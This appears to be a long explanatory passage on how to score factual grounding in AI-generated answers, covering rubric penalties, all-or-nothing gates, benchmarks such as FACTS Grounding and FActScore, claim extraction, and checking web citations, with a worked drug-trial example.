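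An evaluator can instead score the share of claims or sentences that pass. Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics*, the documentation for a commercial evaluation service, describes such a metric for AI agents. A judge checks each sentence of the agent's answer against material such as tool results, and the score is the share of sentences that are supported or need no support. Opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers need no support, but general background does. On a literal reading, the metric would fail sentence 7 of Answer A, on placebo effects, along with sentences 2 and 6, giving a score of 5/8, or 0.63. This method no longer penalises length, but it rewards padding. Adding eight supported sentences copied from the trial report would raise the score to 13/16, or 0.81, without correcting any errors.

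Deducting points per claim, up to a limit, is a reasonable compromise. The limit also sets a lowest possible total, which the min-normalised formula needs. With at most three deductions of six points each, Answer A would score 16/30, or 0.53, a blank answer 0.60 and Answer B 0.87.

### Gates

A gate is a rule that sets the whole score to zero if one criterion fails. Google Cloud's metric for answers based on a supplied document has a gate. In the current version, grounding_v2, Gemini 3.5 Flash labels each sentence supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of attribution. One unsupported or contradictory sentence makes the score 0. Otherwise the score is the share of sentences with the other two labels, which is then always 1. The metric can therefore return only 0 or 1, although the documentation gives a range of 0 to 1. An answer with one unsupported or contradictory sentence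 in twenty would get 0 on this metric and 0.95 on the metric for agents, which has no gate.

Answer A fails this gate and Answer B passes. An answer consisting only of "The results are encouraging" would also pass, so a grounding gate also needs a check that the answer completes the task.

Jacovi and colleagues' FACTS Grounding benchmark fails an answer if it contains even one ungrounded claim or evades the request. It consists of 1,719 requests about documents, and 860 of the requests are public. In the original version, three models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, judged the answers. A model's raw score is the percentage of its answers that each judge passes, averaged over the judges.

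Jacovi and colleagues disqualified an answer for evasion only if all three judges agreed, because they wanted to remove the worst evasions and otherwise measure grounding. Answer B would probably not be disqualified, since it reports the main result.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* describes the second version of the benchmark, which keeps the requests and the two checks but replaces the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The latest available standings are from December 2025, so they predate the current generation of models.

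| Model | FACTS Grounding score (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1 |
| o3 | 36.2 |
| o4 mini | 29.3 |

The margins of error are mostly a little over two points, so second to fourth place are effectively tied. Grounding scores aren't closely related to general knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 31% of the suite's closed-book questions correctly, against 57% for o3, yet its grounding score was almost twice as high. The top four models all come from the two companies whose models do the judging. Models tend to favour their own output, which is why the benchmark uses more than one judge, but favouritism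 towards a whole company's models would not explain why GPT-5.1 and o3 did so badly.

If a typical answer made 20 independent claims, a model that scored 74% would have about 98.5% of its claims grounded, so the score doesn't mean that 26% of claims were ungrounded. If each claim has a 98% chance of being grounded, a ten-claim answer passes 82% of the time and a 50-claim answer 36%. Gates therefore penalise length too, and they give an answer with one ungrounded claim the same score as an answer that is entirely invented.

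Such a strict gate makes sense when a single error can make the whole response unusable, as it could in a dosing instruction, but it discards too much information for most rubrics. A gate can also apply to only one branch of a rubric, as the critical nodes do in Mind2Web 2, a benchmark for agents that search the web.

### Grounding as a separate number

An evaluator can also report grounding separately, which avoids having to decide how many points to deduct for an invented claim. Harvey does this for citations in BigLaw Bench, which has a source score alongside its answer score. The source score is the percentage of correct statements that the model backs with an accurate source. If the rubric requires the answer to say that a termination fee is $10,000,000, the matching source point requires a reference for that figure, so an answer can get every fact right and still have a low source score.

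In Harvey's follow-up post on sources, *BigLaw Bench* (2024), a sentence that needs a source earns a point if it links to a document that proves it and loses a point if it has no source. Unnecessary references don't affect the score. A link to the right document is enough, although Harvey asks its own systems for the exact passage. Harvey did not prompt the other models for sources on the benchmark, because doing so made their answers worse. In one example, ChatGPT's answer became much shorter when the prompt asked for references, and it got a termination fee and a deadline wrong. The source score therefore partly measures whether a model cites sources without being asked, which favours a product designed to do so.

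FACTS Multimodal, the part of the FACTS suite that tests answers to questions about images, gives each answer two verdicts, coverage and no-contradiction. People wrote a list of facts for each of about 1,500 questions and marked some as essential. An answer passes coverage if it includes the essential facts, and it passes no-contradiction if nothing in it conflicts with the listed facts, common knowledge or the image. The headline accuracy counts only answers that pass both.

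Answers get no credit for including the non-essential facts, but these facts help to catch errors. For one question, the model had to describe a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet. Its answer covered all four essential facts but said that the artist's signature was in small white text in the bottom right corner. The answer failed because it contradicted a non-essential fact, which was that the artist's name appears in black text below the mural.

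Separate verdicts on coverage and contradiction show how a model fails. GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 had similar coverage of the essential facts (58.3% and 57.8%), but 65.0% of GPT-5.1's answers were free of contradictions, compared with 32.0% of Grok 4's. Gemini 3 Pro had better coverage than GPT-5 (68.4% against 59.9%), but fewer of its answers were free of contradictions (57.3% against 64.7%). Their accuracy differed by only two points, yet a user who wanted complete descriptions would prefer Gemini 3 Pro, and one who wanted reliable descriptions would prefer GPT-5.

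However, a no-contradiction verdict would miss Answer A's claim about people over 75, which the trial report neither supports nor contradicts. It would catch the wrong duration, which contradicts the report.

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) evaluates research reports and gives separate percentages for coverage, citation faithfulness and claim groundedness. Faithfulness is the share of claims with a citation that their cited sources support, and groundedness is the share of all claims that have such support. On one set of questions, OpenAI's research agent scored 63.6% for faithfulness but 28.8% for groundedness, which implies that it cited a source for a little under half of its claims.

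The separate figures were most useful when the agents revised their work. Chen and colleagues told the agents only to reflect on their reports and revise them. On the same questions, Perplexity's agent then scored 5.2 points lower on coverage and 4.6 points higher on presentation, but its citation faithfulness fell from 71.7% to 16.1%. Coverage and presentation alone would have suggested that the reports were about as good as before.

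Anyone who has to choose one model or train on one reward still needs to combine the separate scores, though. It is probably best to publish both the separate scores and the total.

### How large the penalty should be

The size of a penalty implies a level of confidence. Suppose a claim earns *a* points if it is right and costs *b* points if it is wrong, and that leaving it out scores zero. If the probability of being right is *p*, the claim gains *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b* on average. This is positive only when

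> *p* > *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

For the trial's duration, *a* is 2 and *b* is 6, so a model should state it only if it is more than 75% sure that the grader will find the claim supported. A model that has the trial report can judge this mostly by reading carefully. Both formulas that divide by weights give the same threshold, since they only rescale the points.

A single penalty sets a different threshold for each claim:

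| Claim | Reward | Confidence demanded by −6 | Penalty needed to demand 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain result | +5 | 55% | −15 |
| Enrolment | +3 | 67% | −9 |
| Dropouts or duration | +2 | 75% | −6 |
| Anything not in the rubric | 0 | 100% | Any penalty demands 100% |

The rubric is most lenient on guesses about the main result, where an error would probably do the most harm. An author who wants the same standard throughout must scale each penalty with its reward. As the last row shows, any grounding penalty makes a claim that earns nothing not worth the risk, so a model that aims purely for score would leave out useful additions that the rubric's author didn't think to reward.

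High confidence thresholds also require large penalties. For a claim worth 2 points, a 90% threshold requires a penalty of 18 points, more than the rest of the rubric combined. Akyürek and colleagues limit weights to between −10 and +10, so a single penalty on their scale cannot set a threshold above 50% for a claim worth 10 points.

The calculation assumes that each bad claim lowers the score by *b*. Under the flat penalty, *b* drops to zero after the first bad claim, and so does the threshold. Under a gate, *b* is everything the answer has earned so far, so the threshold rises as the answer earns more points. For a 2-point claim, the threshold is 60% confidence when the answer has 3 secure points and 83% when it has 10.

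### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose choosing the threshold *t* first and stating it in the instructions, which tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. By the formula above, answering then raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds *t*. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. The penalty for 75% gives the same ratio as −6 to +2, although the paper misprints it as 2.

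Their argument starts from ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, where "I don't know" earns nothing and a guess might earn a point, so a model scores best by never abstaining. Of ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but admitting ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Published results show how much the penalty matters. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports how often models answered closed-book questions correctly and how often they declined to answer. The last two columns of the table below apply a penalty to those figures.

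| Model | Right (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 1.4 | 22.2 | 54.2 | 9.8 |
| o3 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 41.1 | 15.9 | −66.3 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 31.0 | 24.7 | −37.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 16.4 | −0.4 | −33.2 |

o3 scores higher than GPT-5 on accuracy alone, but lower with any error penalty above about 0.13 points. With a penalty of 3, GPT-5 mini overtakes GPT-5 even though it declined to answer two-thirds of the questions, and only Gemini 3 Pro scores higher than a model that never answers. The comparison is somewhat unfair because nobody told these models about a penalty. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the threshold. One model could then in principle be best at every threshold, instead of being limited to a single trade-off between wrong answers and declined questions that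 can't be best for every user.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) makes a similar point about training: a fixed penalty produces a model suited to one confidence threshold. One earlier method, TruthRL, sets the penalty equal to the reward, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. Another, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty.

The proposal works only if models act on the number they are given, and the evidence that they do is poor. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four small open models on short factual questions. The prompt used a later wording from Kalai and colleagues, in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t*. This moves the zero point, much as crediting avoided faults does, but leaves the incentive unchanged. At a threshold of 75%, adding a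 line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. They hardly responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave the probability that their answer was correct.

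Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that the four leading models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the confidence threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored lower than if they had always abstained. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models Use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that Gemma 27B, given no threshold, answered when its confidence was above about 39%. That would be the right policy if a mistake lost about 0.6 of the points a correct answer gained. Moon also reports that, in the same work, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer whenever its confidence was above 10%.

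Software, rather than the model, can apply the threshold. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability, and released the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a 50% threshold to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The conversion did not always work on new material. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set about more obscure subjects, the results at the 75% threshold were worse than never answering.

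Confidence targets also work less well for long answers than for single questions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories. Under their framework, a biography with one false date would count as an error, as it would under a gate, and they say it would be natural to consider degrees of error. A rubric can do this by giving each claim its own reward and penalty. They also concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, which varies with the problem and the user, and they settle for thresholds that may be somewhat arbitrary. Setting the penalty is easier in a rubric for one task, because the harm from a false safety claim in a trial summary, for example, is easier to estimate than the harm from errors in general.

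A penalty of −6 can still suit the trial summary, because a penalty in an evaluation records how much an error harms the reader, whether or not the model takes the penalty into account. But the penalty applies only if the grader notices the error. A judge that catches half of the bad claims halves the expected penalty. Even if the claims it misses earn nothing, the confidence above which making a claim raises the expected score, with +2 for a good claim and −6 for a bad one, falls from 75% to 60%.

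## Deciding whether a claim is supported by a given document

Most automated methods for applying a grounding criterion follow roughly the same order. They split the answer into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, set aside anything that needs no support, find the relevant passage in the document, label each claim and combine the labels into a score. A mistake at any step can change the score, even if the grader compares claims with evidence perfectly.

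### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave the procedure its present form. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted a list of "atomic facts" for each biography, meaning short statements that each carry one piece of information, and people corrected the list. Other people then checked each fact against Wikipedia. An answer's score is a simple share:

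> FActScore = facts the source supports ÷ all facts in the answer

A model's score is the average over the prompts it did not decline. ChatGPT scored 58%.

FActScore checks units smaller than the sentence because ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 facts each, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. A grader who gives such a sentence a single verdict must either reject the supported facts along with the unsupported ones or use a label for partial support, which graders may apply inconsistently.

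The formula assumes that support is never debatable, that every fact matters equally and that the source doesn't conflict with itself. These assumptions hold fairly well for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but not for the trial summary, where a false safety claim matters far more than a wrong enrolment figure. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024. It replaced Wikipedia with Google results so that it could handle questions on any subject. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), SAFE extracts claims with FActScore's prompt, has a model rewrite vague references, and then has the model drop claims that are irrelevant to the question. Song and colleagues found that the last step also dropped claims worth checking. The rewriting and filtering steps were also expensive,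 costing about $1.70 per 100 claims for the fixed prompt text alone. Their own extractor, VeriScore, combines all three steps into one.

### Splitting the answer into claims

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can lose a qualifier. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. RefChecker, which reduces text to triples of subject, relation and object, extracts "France has population of 64.5 million" as a separate claim. A grader could mark that claim false if its source counts the overseas departments. VeriScore keeps the sentence whole, so if the year is wrong, the population figure fails with it. TriQua attaches the year and the exclusion to the main triple as qualifiers and checks each part, so if only the year is wrong, the other two parts still pass.

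The gain from this is small. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, with the largest Qwen model as judge, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.085 for RefChecker and 0.090 for VeriScore.

Splitting a response too finely produces trivial claims. SAFE turned one remark about Longwood House into four claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place" and ending with the claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. Each claim counts equally, so trivia can raise a score, and an error repeated in overlapping claims can lower it several times. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that splitting has no natural stopping point. A sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York yields one claim per state, but it could be split further into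 claims such as "California exists".

Splitting a claim too coarsely can let unsupported parts pass. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that its system sometimes left a multi-part claim whole and then judged it supported when the evidence covered only part of it.

Extractors rarely misstate the answer outright. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found one that misstated the answer. Omissions are a bigger problem. Metropolitansky and Larson compared four extractors, all using GPT-4o, on answers from Microsoft's Copilot. The four included their own method, Claimify, and DnD, an earlier method that splits and rewrites text in a single prompt.

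| Extractor | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the answer (%) | Checkable content captured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0 | 87.6 |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6 | 87.4 |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2 | 56.1 |

The claims VeriScore extracted were the most accurate, but it missed almost half of the checkable content. This is a serious fault for a grounding criterion, because a grader cannot penalise an invented claim that the extractor left out.

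### Making each claim intelligible alone

Decontextualisation means rewriting a claim so that it can be understood without the surrounding text. FActScore's prompt does not resolve pronouns, so one claim extracted from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty was "His notable film credits include The Game", which does not identify him. Resolving a pronoun wrongly is worse, because it can lead the grader to mark a correct claim as contradicted. This would happen if an answer read "The trial compared the drug with a placebo. Patients taking it had 18% less pain" and the extractor took "it" to mean the placebo.

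VeriScore reduces this risk by showing the model up to three sentences before the one it is working on and one after. Claimify also has its model decide whether readers who saw the context would probably agree on one meaning, and discards the sentence if they wouldn't. One example is a sentence about AI advancing renewable energy and agriculture "at Company A and Company B", which could mean both advances at both companies or one at each. Discarding such sentences prevents unfair verdicts, but it would also let vague fabricated claims go unchecked against the document. It seems safer to have a person review them.

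A claim can also look complete when it isn't. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith defends government regulation. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" omits the context of electric vehicles, so it might be judged false if a search finds that he opposes regulation of AI. To measure the problem, they had a model write the fullest possible version of each claim, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. With Google search, the verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and for up to 13% of the other extractors' claims. Some of those differences may come from differences in the search results, because each version was searched separately.

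Missing context matters less when the grader already has the right document. For example, a model can often guess who "he" is from a document about one man. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested the effect of missing context by having GPT-4 rewrite sentences from seven datasets to stand alone. GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of the sentences, depending on the dataset. GPT-4's average accuracy as a checker stayed at 75.3%, while the cost rose by half.

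Rewriting a claim can also add details that were not in the original text, as Liu and colleagues found VeriScore sometimes did. Claimify puts inferred words in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace", so readers can see what it added.

### Setting aside what needs no support

FActScore and SAFE are meant to check everything, including remarks such as "I am 1000% better". VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims about events and states, and leaves out advice, fiction and opinion. It extracted 0.03 claims per sentence from GPT-4's short stories and 2.31 from its continuations of non-fiction books. Three raters compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. In the Copilot comparison, Claimify correctly extracted nothing from 88.3% of the sentences that contained no factual claim, while SAFE did so for 6.5%.

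However, an opinion can contain a factual claim. "The results are encouraging" needs no support, but "the results in older patients are encouraging" implies that the trial had older patients. If it had none, a filter that discards the whole sentence as opinion would miss the error. Claimify's selection step instead rewrites mixed sentences to keep the checkable part.

The score also depends on whether irrelevant facts stay in the denominator. Min and colleagues let graders label a fact irrelevant, for example because it depended on an earlier fact that proved unsupported, but they kept such facts in the denominator. PerplexityAI, a search-based system, often copied irrelevant search results. Its FActScore was 71.5%, and the published label counts imply that it would have been about 85% without the irrelevant facts.

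Quotations are also hard to judge. PerplexityAI copied a journalist's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman from Wikipedia and presented it as its own statement. Graders marked the statement unsupported, although the words were on the page. Their judgment seems right, because the page supports only the claim that a journalist wrote those words.

### Finding the evidence and choosing a label

A grader can read all of the half-page trial report for every claim. With longer material it has to find the right passage, and if it fails, splitting the claims may do more harm than good. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues tested this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), using 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news. They split the rumours into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the sentences in news articles that settled each one. A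 language model then judged whether each rumour was true. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.56 when it received the whole rumour and all the articles.

Splitting the rumour into pieces and repeating all the articles after each piece raised the score to 0.59. Giving each piece only its own evidence raised it to 0.63. In both cases the model was given the correct label for every piece, which no real grader has. When the model used its own predicted labels, it scored 0.60 with matched evidence and 0.43 with the repeated articles, on a smaller test set.

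Once the grader has the evidence, it labels the claim. Song and colleagues call a claim supported only if the evidence supports every part of it, and contradicted if the evidence refutes any part. They call all other claims inconclusive, including those on which sources disagree. Google Cloud's metric for agents has a separate label, "disputed", for disagreement within the evidence. It also returns an excerpt with each supported, contradictory or disputed verdict, which a person can check in seconds. An "unsupported" verdict is harder to audit because the judge found nothing to excerpt.

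Which labels count as errors can matter more than how well the claims are labelled. When people labelled 320 of VeriScore's claims using search results, 55% were supported, 42% inconclusive and only 2.8% contradicted. Song and colleagues count both inconclusive and contradicted claims as unsupported. In a 2024 post on legal tasks, Harvey counts a claim as a hallucination only if a source disproves it. Under that definition, the error rate in the VeriScore sample would be 2.8% instead of 45%. Harvey's published rates, 0.2% for its own assistant and 0.7% to 1.3% for general-purpose models, are therefore not comparable with a FActScore.

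The model that assigns the labels can be small. The best MiniCheck verifier has 770 million parameters. For part of its training data, GPT-3.5 split a claim into facts, and for each fact GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote one document that contained all the sentences and others that each left one out and so no longer supported the claim. To tell these documents apart, a model has to check every fact in the claim. On a collection of ten datasets, the verifier averaged 74.7% accuracy, close to GPT-4's 75.3%, and the whole test cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4.

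Those are 2024 models and prices, but researchers still use small verifiers. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) scores citations with a small verifier that estimates the probability that a source implies a claim, and counts 0.5 or more as support. Moving the cut-off between 0.3 and 0.7 changed the scores but not the conclusions about which set-ups did better. Such scores are probably more trustworthy for comparing systems than as absolute rates of support.

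### Labelling and scoring Answer A

These are the labels for the eight sentences of Answer A, with the trial report as the only evidence:

| Sentence | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 240 patients enrolled | Supported | The report gives this number |
| 2. The trial lasted 24 weeks | Contradicted | The report gives 12 weeks |
| 3. Pain fell 18% on the drug, 11% on placebo | Supported | The report gives both figures |
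| 4. A gap of seven percentage points | Supported | 18 − 11 = 7 |
| 5. Six patients dropped out | Supported | The report gives this number |
| 6. The drug is safe for people over 75 | Unsupported | Nobody over 75 enrolled |
| 7. Placebo effects are common in pain trials | Unsupported | The report covers only this trial |
| 8. The results are encouraging | Needs no support | Opinion |

Graders who agree about what the trial report contains can still reach different scores. A grader who leaves out only the opinion finds four of seven claims supported, or 57%. One who also accepts the remark about placebo effects as common knowledge counts five of seven, or 71%. One who leaves out that remark too, on the grounds that it needs no support, counts four of six, or 67%. Splitting sentence 3 into a claim about the drug and a claim about the placebo changes the original 57% to five of eight, or 63%.

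Answer B scores 100%, because both of its sentences are supported. SAFE and VeriScore offset this advantage of short answers by combining precision, the share of claims that are supported, with a form of recall:

> recall = supported claims ÷ *K*, up to a maximum of 1
>
> F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*K* is a target number of claims, which Song and colleagues set to the median number that models produced on the same kind of task. With *K* = 5, Answer A gets 0.67 and Answer B gets 0.57, so the order reverses. This kind of recall counts supported claims whether or not the user wanted them, so precision alone is a better choice for a rubric that already has coverage items.

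Some criteria need one verdict for the whole answer. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives a rule for combining the labels of a split claim: the whole is refuted if the evidence refutes any part, undecided if it refutes none but leaves some part undecided, and supported otherwise. This rule would make Answer A refuted. Elsewhere, the paper describes a majority vote, under which Answer A would pass because four of its seven claims are supported.

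A majority vote over an answer's sentences is plainly wrong for a grounding criterion, but requiring every sentence to pass is severe. Wang and colleagues count an answer as grounded only if it has no unsupported or contradictory sentence. Under this rule, a small Qwen model that wrote about 16 factual sentences per answer passed 21% of the time.

### Checking claim by claim or all at once

Claim-by-claim checking can take many comparisons. The biographies in Min and colleagues' study contained 26 to 41 facts on average, depending on the system, so checking each fact against five passages takes 130 to 205 comparisons for an answer of 110 to 150 words.

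Splitting a single sentence into smaller claims before checking it often helps little. *MiniCheck* compared checking whole sentences with splitting them and requiring every piece to pass. Splitting doubled GPT-4's cost and raised its accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, while it lowered the small MiniCheck verifier's accuracy by 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues found much the same in 2026 on ClearFacts, a set of short claims with evidence supplied. Their larger Qwen judge had an F1 score of 86.2% without splitting, 85.9% with TriQua's splitting and 83.6% with VeriScore's. Splitting made the judge too strict, because one refuted piece could fail a claim that people had accepted.

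*CREDENCE*, by contrast, found that splitting claims improved accuracy on all five of its benchmarks, from 0.2 points on claims that were already simple to 25.8 points on complex scientific ones. Its judge was an 8-billion-parameter model, much smaller than Liu and colleagues', and may have had more trouble checking several facts at once. The MiniCheck verifier is even smaller, but it was trained specifically to do this.

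The most direct comparison for whole answers is *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026). Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labelled the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. One prompt was to list and check the candidate's claims, another was to give an overall judgement against a short rubric, and a third was to list the points in the reference and look for each in the candidate. Half of the candidates were copies of the reference. The rest were common misconceptions in one dataset and incomplete answers in another. The table gives the range of accuracy across judge models.

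| Other candidates | Candidate's claims checked (%) | Overall judgement (%) | Reference's points checked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 96.3–97.8 | 93.0–97.0 | 95.5–98.5 |
| Incomplete answers (ASQA) | 55.0–77.8 | 69.8–85.0 | 86.8–97.5 |

Checking the candidate's claims worked well on false answers and badly on incomplete ones, because a list of what an answer contains doesn't show what it leaves out. A grounding check should pass an incomplete answer if all its claims are correct, so the second row doesn't count against using the method for grounding. Zhang relabelled 60 of the candidates by a looser standard, closer to factual correctness. Against those labels, checking the candidate's claims gave 54 or 55 correct verdicts, depending on the judge, and the overall judgement gave 52 or 53. The difference is small and rests on one person's labels, but like the first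 row, it favours checking claims.

Token use was not much of an obstacle in this study, because each judge did everything in one call. On the incomplete answers, listing the claims added 65 to 81 tokens to an average of 410 to 507. On the misconceptions, it used slightly fewer tokens than the overall judgement. *VERDI* (2026) also has the judge extract the claims, give a verdict on each and combine the verdicts in a single call, stopping early if there is nothing to verify.

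Labelling every sentence in one call seems the best default for a short answer and a single document. It leaves a record that a person can check, and it avoids most of the errors that come from splitting sentences into smaller claims and rewriting them. Splitting is worth the trouble when sentences mix several facts and the score gives partial credit, or when each fact needs its own search.

### Hard cases

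A well-formed claim can be hard to label even when the grader has the right passage. The easiest inferences are arithmetic. The trial report supports "The dropout rate was 2.5%" because six is 2.5% of 240. Other inferences are wrong even though they use only words from the source. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that the politician William Waldegrave's grandfather was James II. Wikipedia mentioned a Waldegrave whose grandfather was James II, but he was an earlier holder of a family title. A grader that looks for matching words would pass the claim.

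Overstatement often comes from an adjective. In another biography, PerplexityAI wrote that an actress had appeared in "successful films", including one that was a commercial failure according to Wikipedia. "Patients tolerated the drug well" is a subtler case. Only six people dropped out of the trial, but the report doesn't give their reasons or list any side effects, so the claim is unsupported.

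Whether rounding is acceptable depends on how the answer presents it. "Pain fell by about a fifth" is a fair description of an 18% fall, but "Pain fell by 20%" gives a precise figure that the trial report contradicts. Rounding both results, from 18% and 11% to 20% and 10%, is worse because it widens the gap from seven points to ten. A criterion for numerical work should state its tolerance.

Hedges can be lost when the model writes the answer or during grading. If the trial report added that the drug may improve sleep, the claim "the drug improves sleep" would be unsupported. But if the answer kept "may" and the extractor dropped it, the grader would penalise the model for the extractor's mistake. Reporting verbs need the same care, because "the manufacturer says the drug works" and "the drug works" require different evidence. *CREDENCE* requires its splitter to preserve these verbs.

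Causal wording can change a claim without changing its numbers. Sentence 3 of Answer A correctly reports that pain fell 18% on the drug. "The drug reduced pain by 18%" is unsupported, because pain also fell 11% on placebo, so the drug can account for about seven points at most. If the trial report had noted that patients who slept longer had less pain, "longer sleep relieves pain" would also be unsupported, because pain may have kept the others awake.

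Some claims can be checked only by reading two passages together. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a summary that says airlines call weather and labour problems beyond their control and experts disagree. In the transcript, one speaker describes the airlines' position, and another later accepts the excuse about weather but rejects the one about labour. The summary is wrong about weather, but a grader would notice only by reading what both speakers say. Chaganti's verifier compares a claim with one stretch of the source at a time and keeps the highest score, so it could make the reverse error, rejecting a correct claim whose support is split between two distant passages.

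No single passage can confirm a claim that a document omits something. A grader can confirm "The trial report does not mention side effects" only by reading the whole report, so a system that retrieves only the three most relevant paragraphs cannot confirm it. Even if that claim is true, it does not support the claim that the drug has no side effects.

The absence of a claim from a document is sometimes evidence against it. Min and colleagues' graders rejected a claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra* because neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentioned it. That is reasonable for film credits, which such pages usually list. The graders also rejected a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity, but the inference is weaker there because a biography could easily omit a donation. They rejected another claim, that Zamfir Arbore had worked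 for the newspaper *Românul*. His page did not mention this, but the newspaper's page did, and Min and colleagues later classed the verdict as an annotation error.

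## Checking answers that cite the web or an agent's own searches

A grader checking a summary of the trial report knows which document to open. If a user instead asks what is known about the drug, the model searches the web, reads some pages and links to a few of them. The model chooses the evidence, which differs from answer to answer, and the pages may change before anyone checks them.

### Support, completeness and truth

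A grader can ask three separate questions about such an answer, each with its own metric.

| Property | Question | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Citation support | Does the cited page support the claim? | Claims their cited pages support ÷ claims with a citation |
| Citation completeness | Does each claim that needs a citation have one? | Claims with a citation ÷ claims that need one |
| Truth | Is the claim true? | True claims ÷ claims checked |

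Suppose an answer makes ten claims that need a citation and cites a page for six of them. Five of those six pages support their claims. Citation support is then 5/6, or 83%, and completeness is 6/10, or 60%. Neither figure measures how many of the ten claims are true. Harvey's source score for legal answers combines support and completeness in one number.

A true claim can have a citation that does not support it. An answer might correctly state that 240 patients enrolled but link to a press release that gives only the pain results. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) reports a similar case involving Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. Asked to identify a fellowship, Operator found the right page, but the link in its answer differed from the real address by a few words, so anyone following it would have found no support for the answer.

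Citations can also become wrong or go missing when several agents share the work. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces such errors through the notes that agents pass to each other. In one case, a note attributed figures on central bank reserves to one World Bank document, but the final report cited another, which lowers citation support. In another, the coordinating agent paraphrased a note citing Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter but left out the citation, which lowers completeness.

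To test whether a claim is true, a grader has to look beyond the answer's own citations. *DeepFact* (2026) presents an agent that checks each claim in a research report separately, in several steps. Its verdicts matched the benchmark's labels 83.4% of the time, 14.3 percentage points more than the best earlier checker built from a research agent. About one verdict in six was still wrong, so a truth score should be read with more caution than a citation score.

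### Support and completeness in ResearcherBench

*ResearcherBench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured support and completeness separately. GPT-4.1 extracted the factual claims from each report and recorded a link for a claim only if a citation directly followed it. GPT-4.1 then read the text of each linked page and judged whether the page supported the claim.

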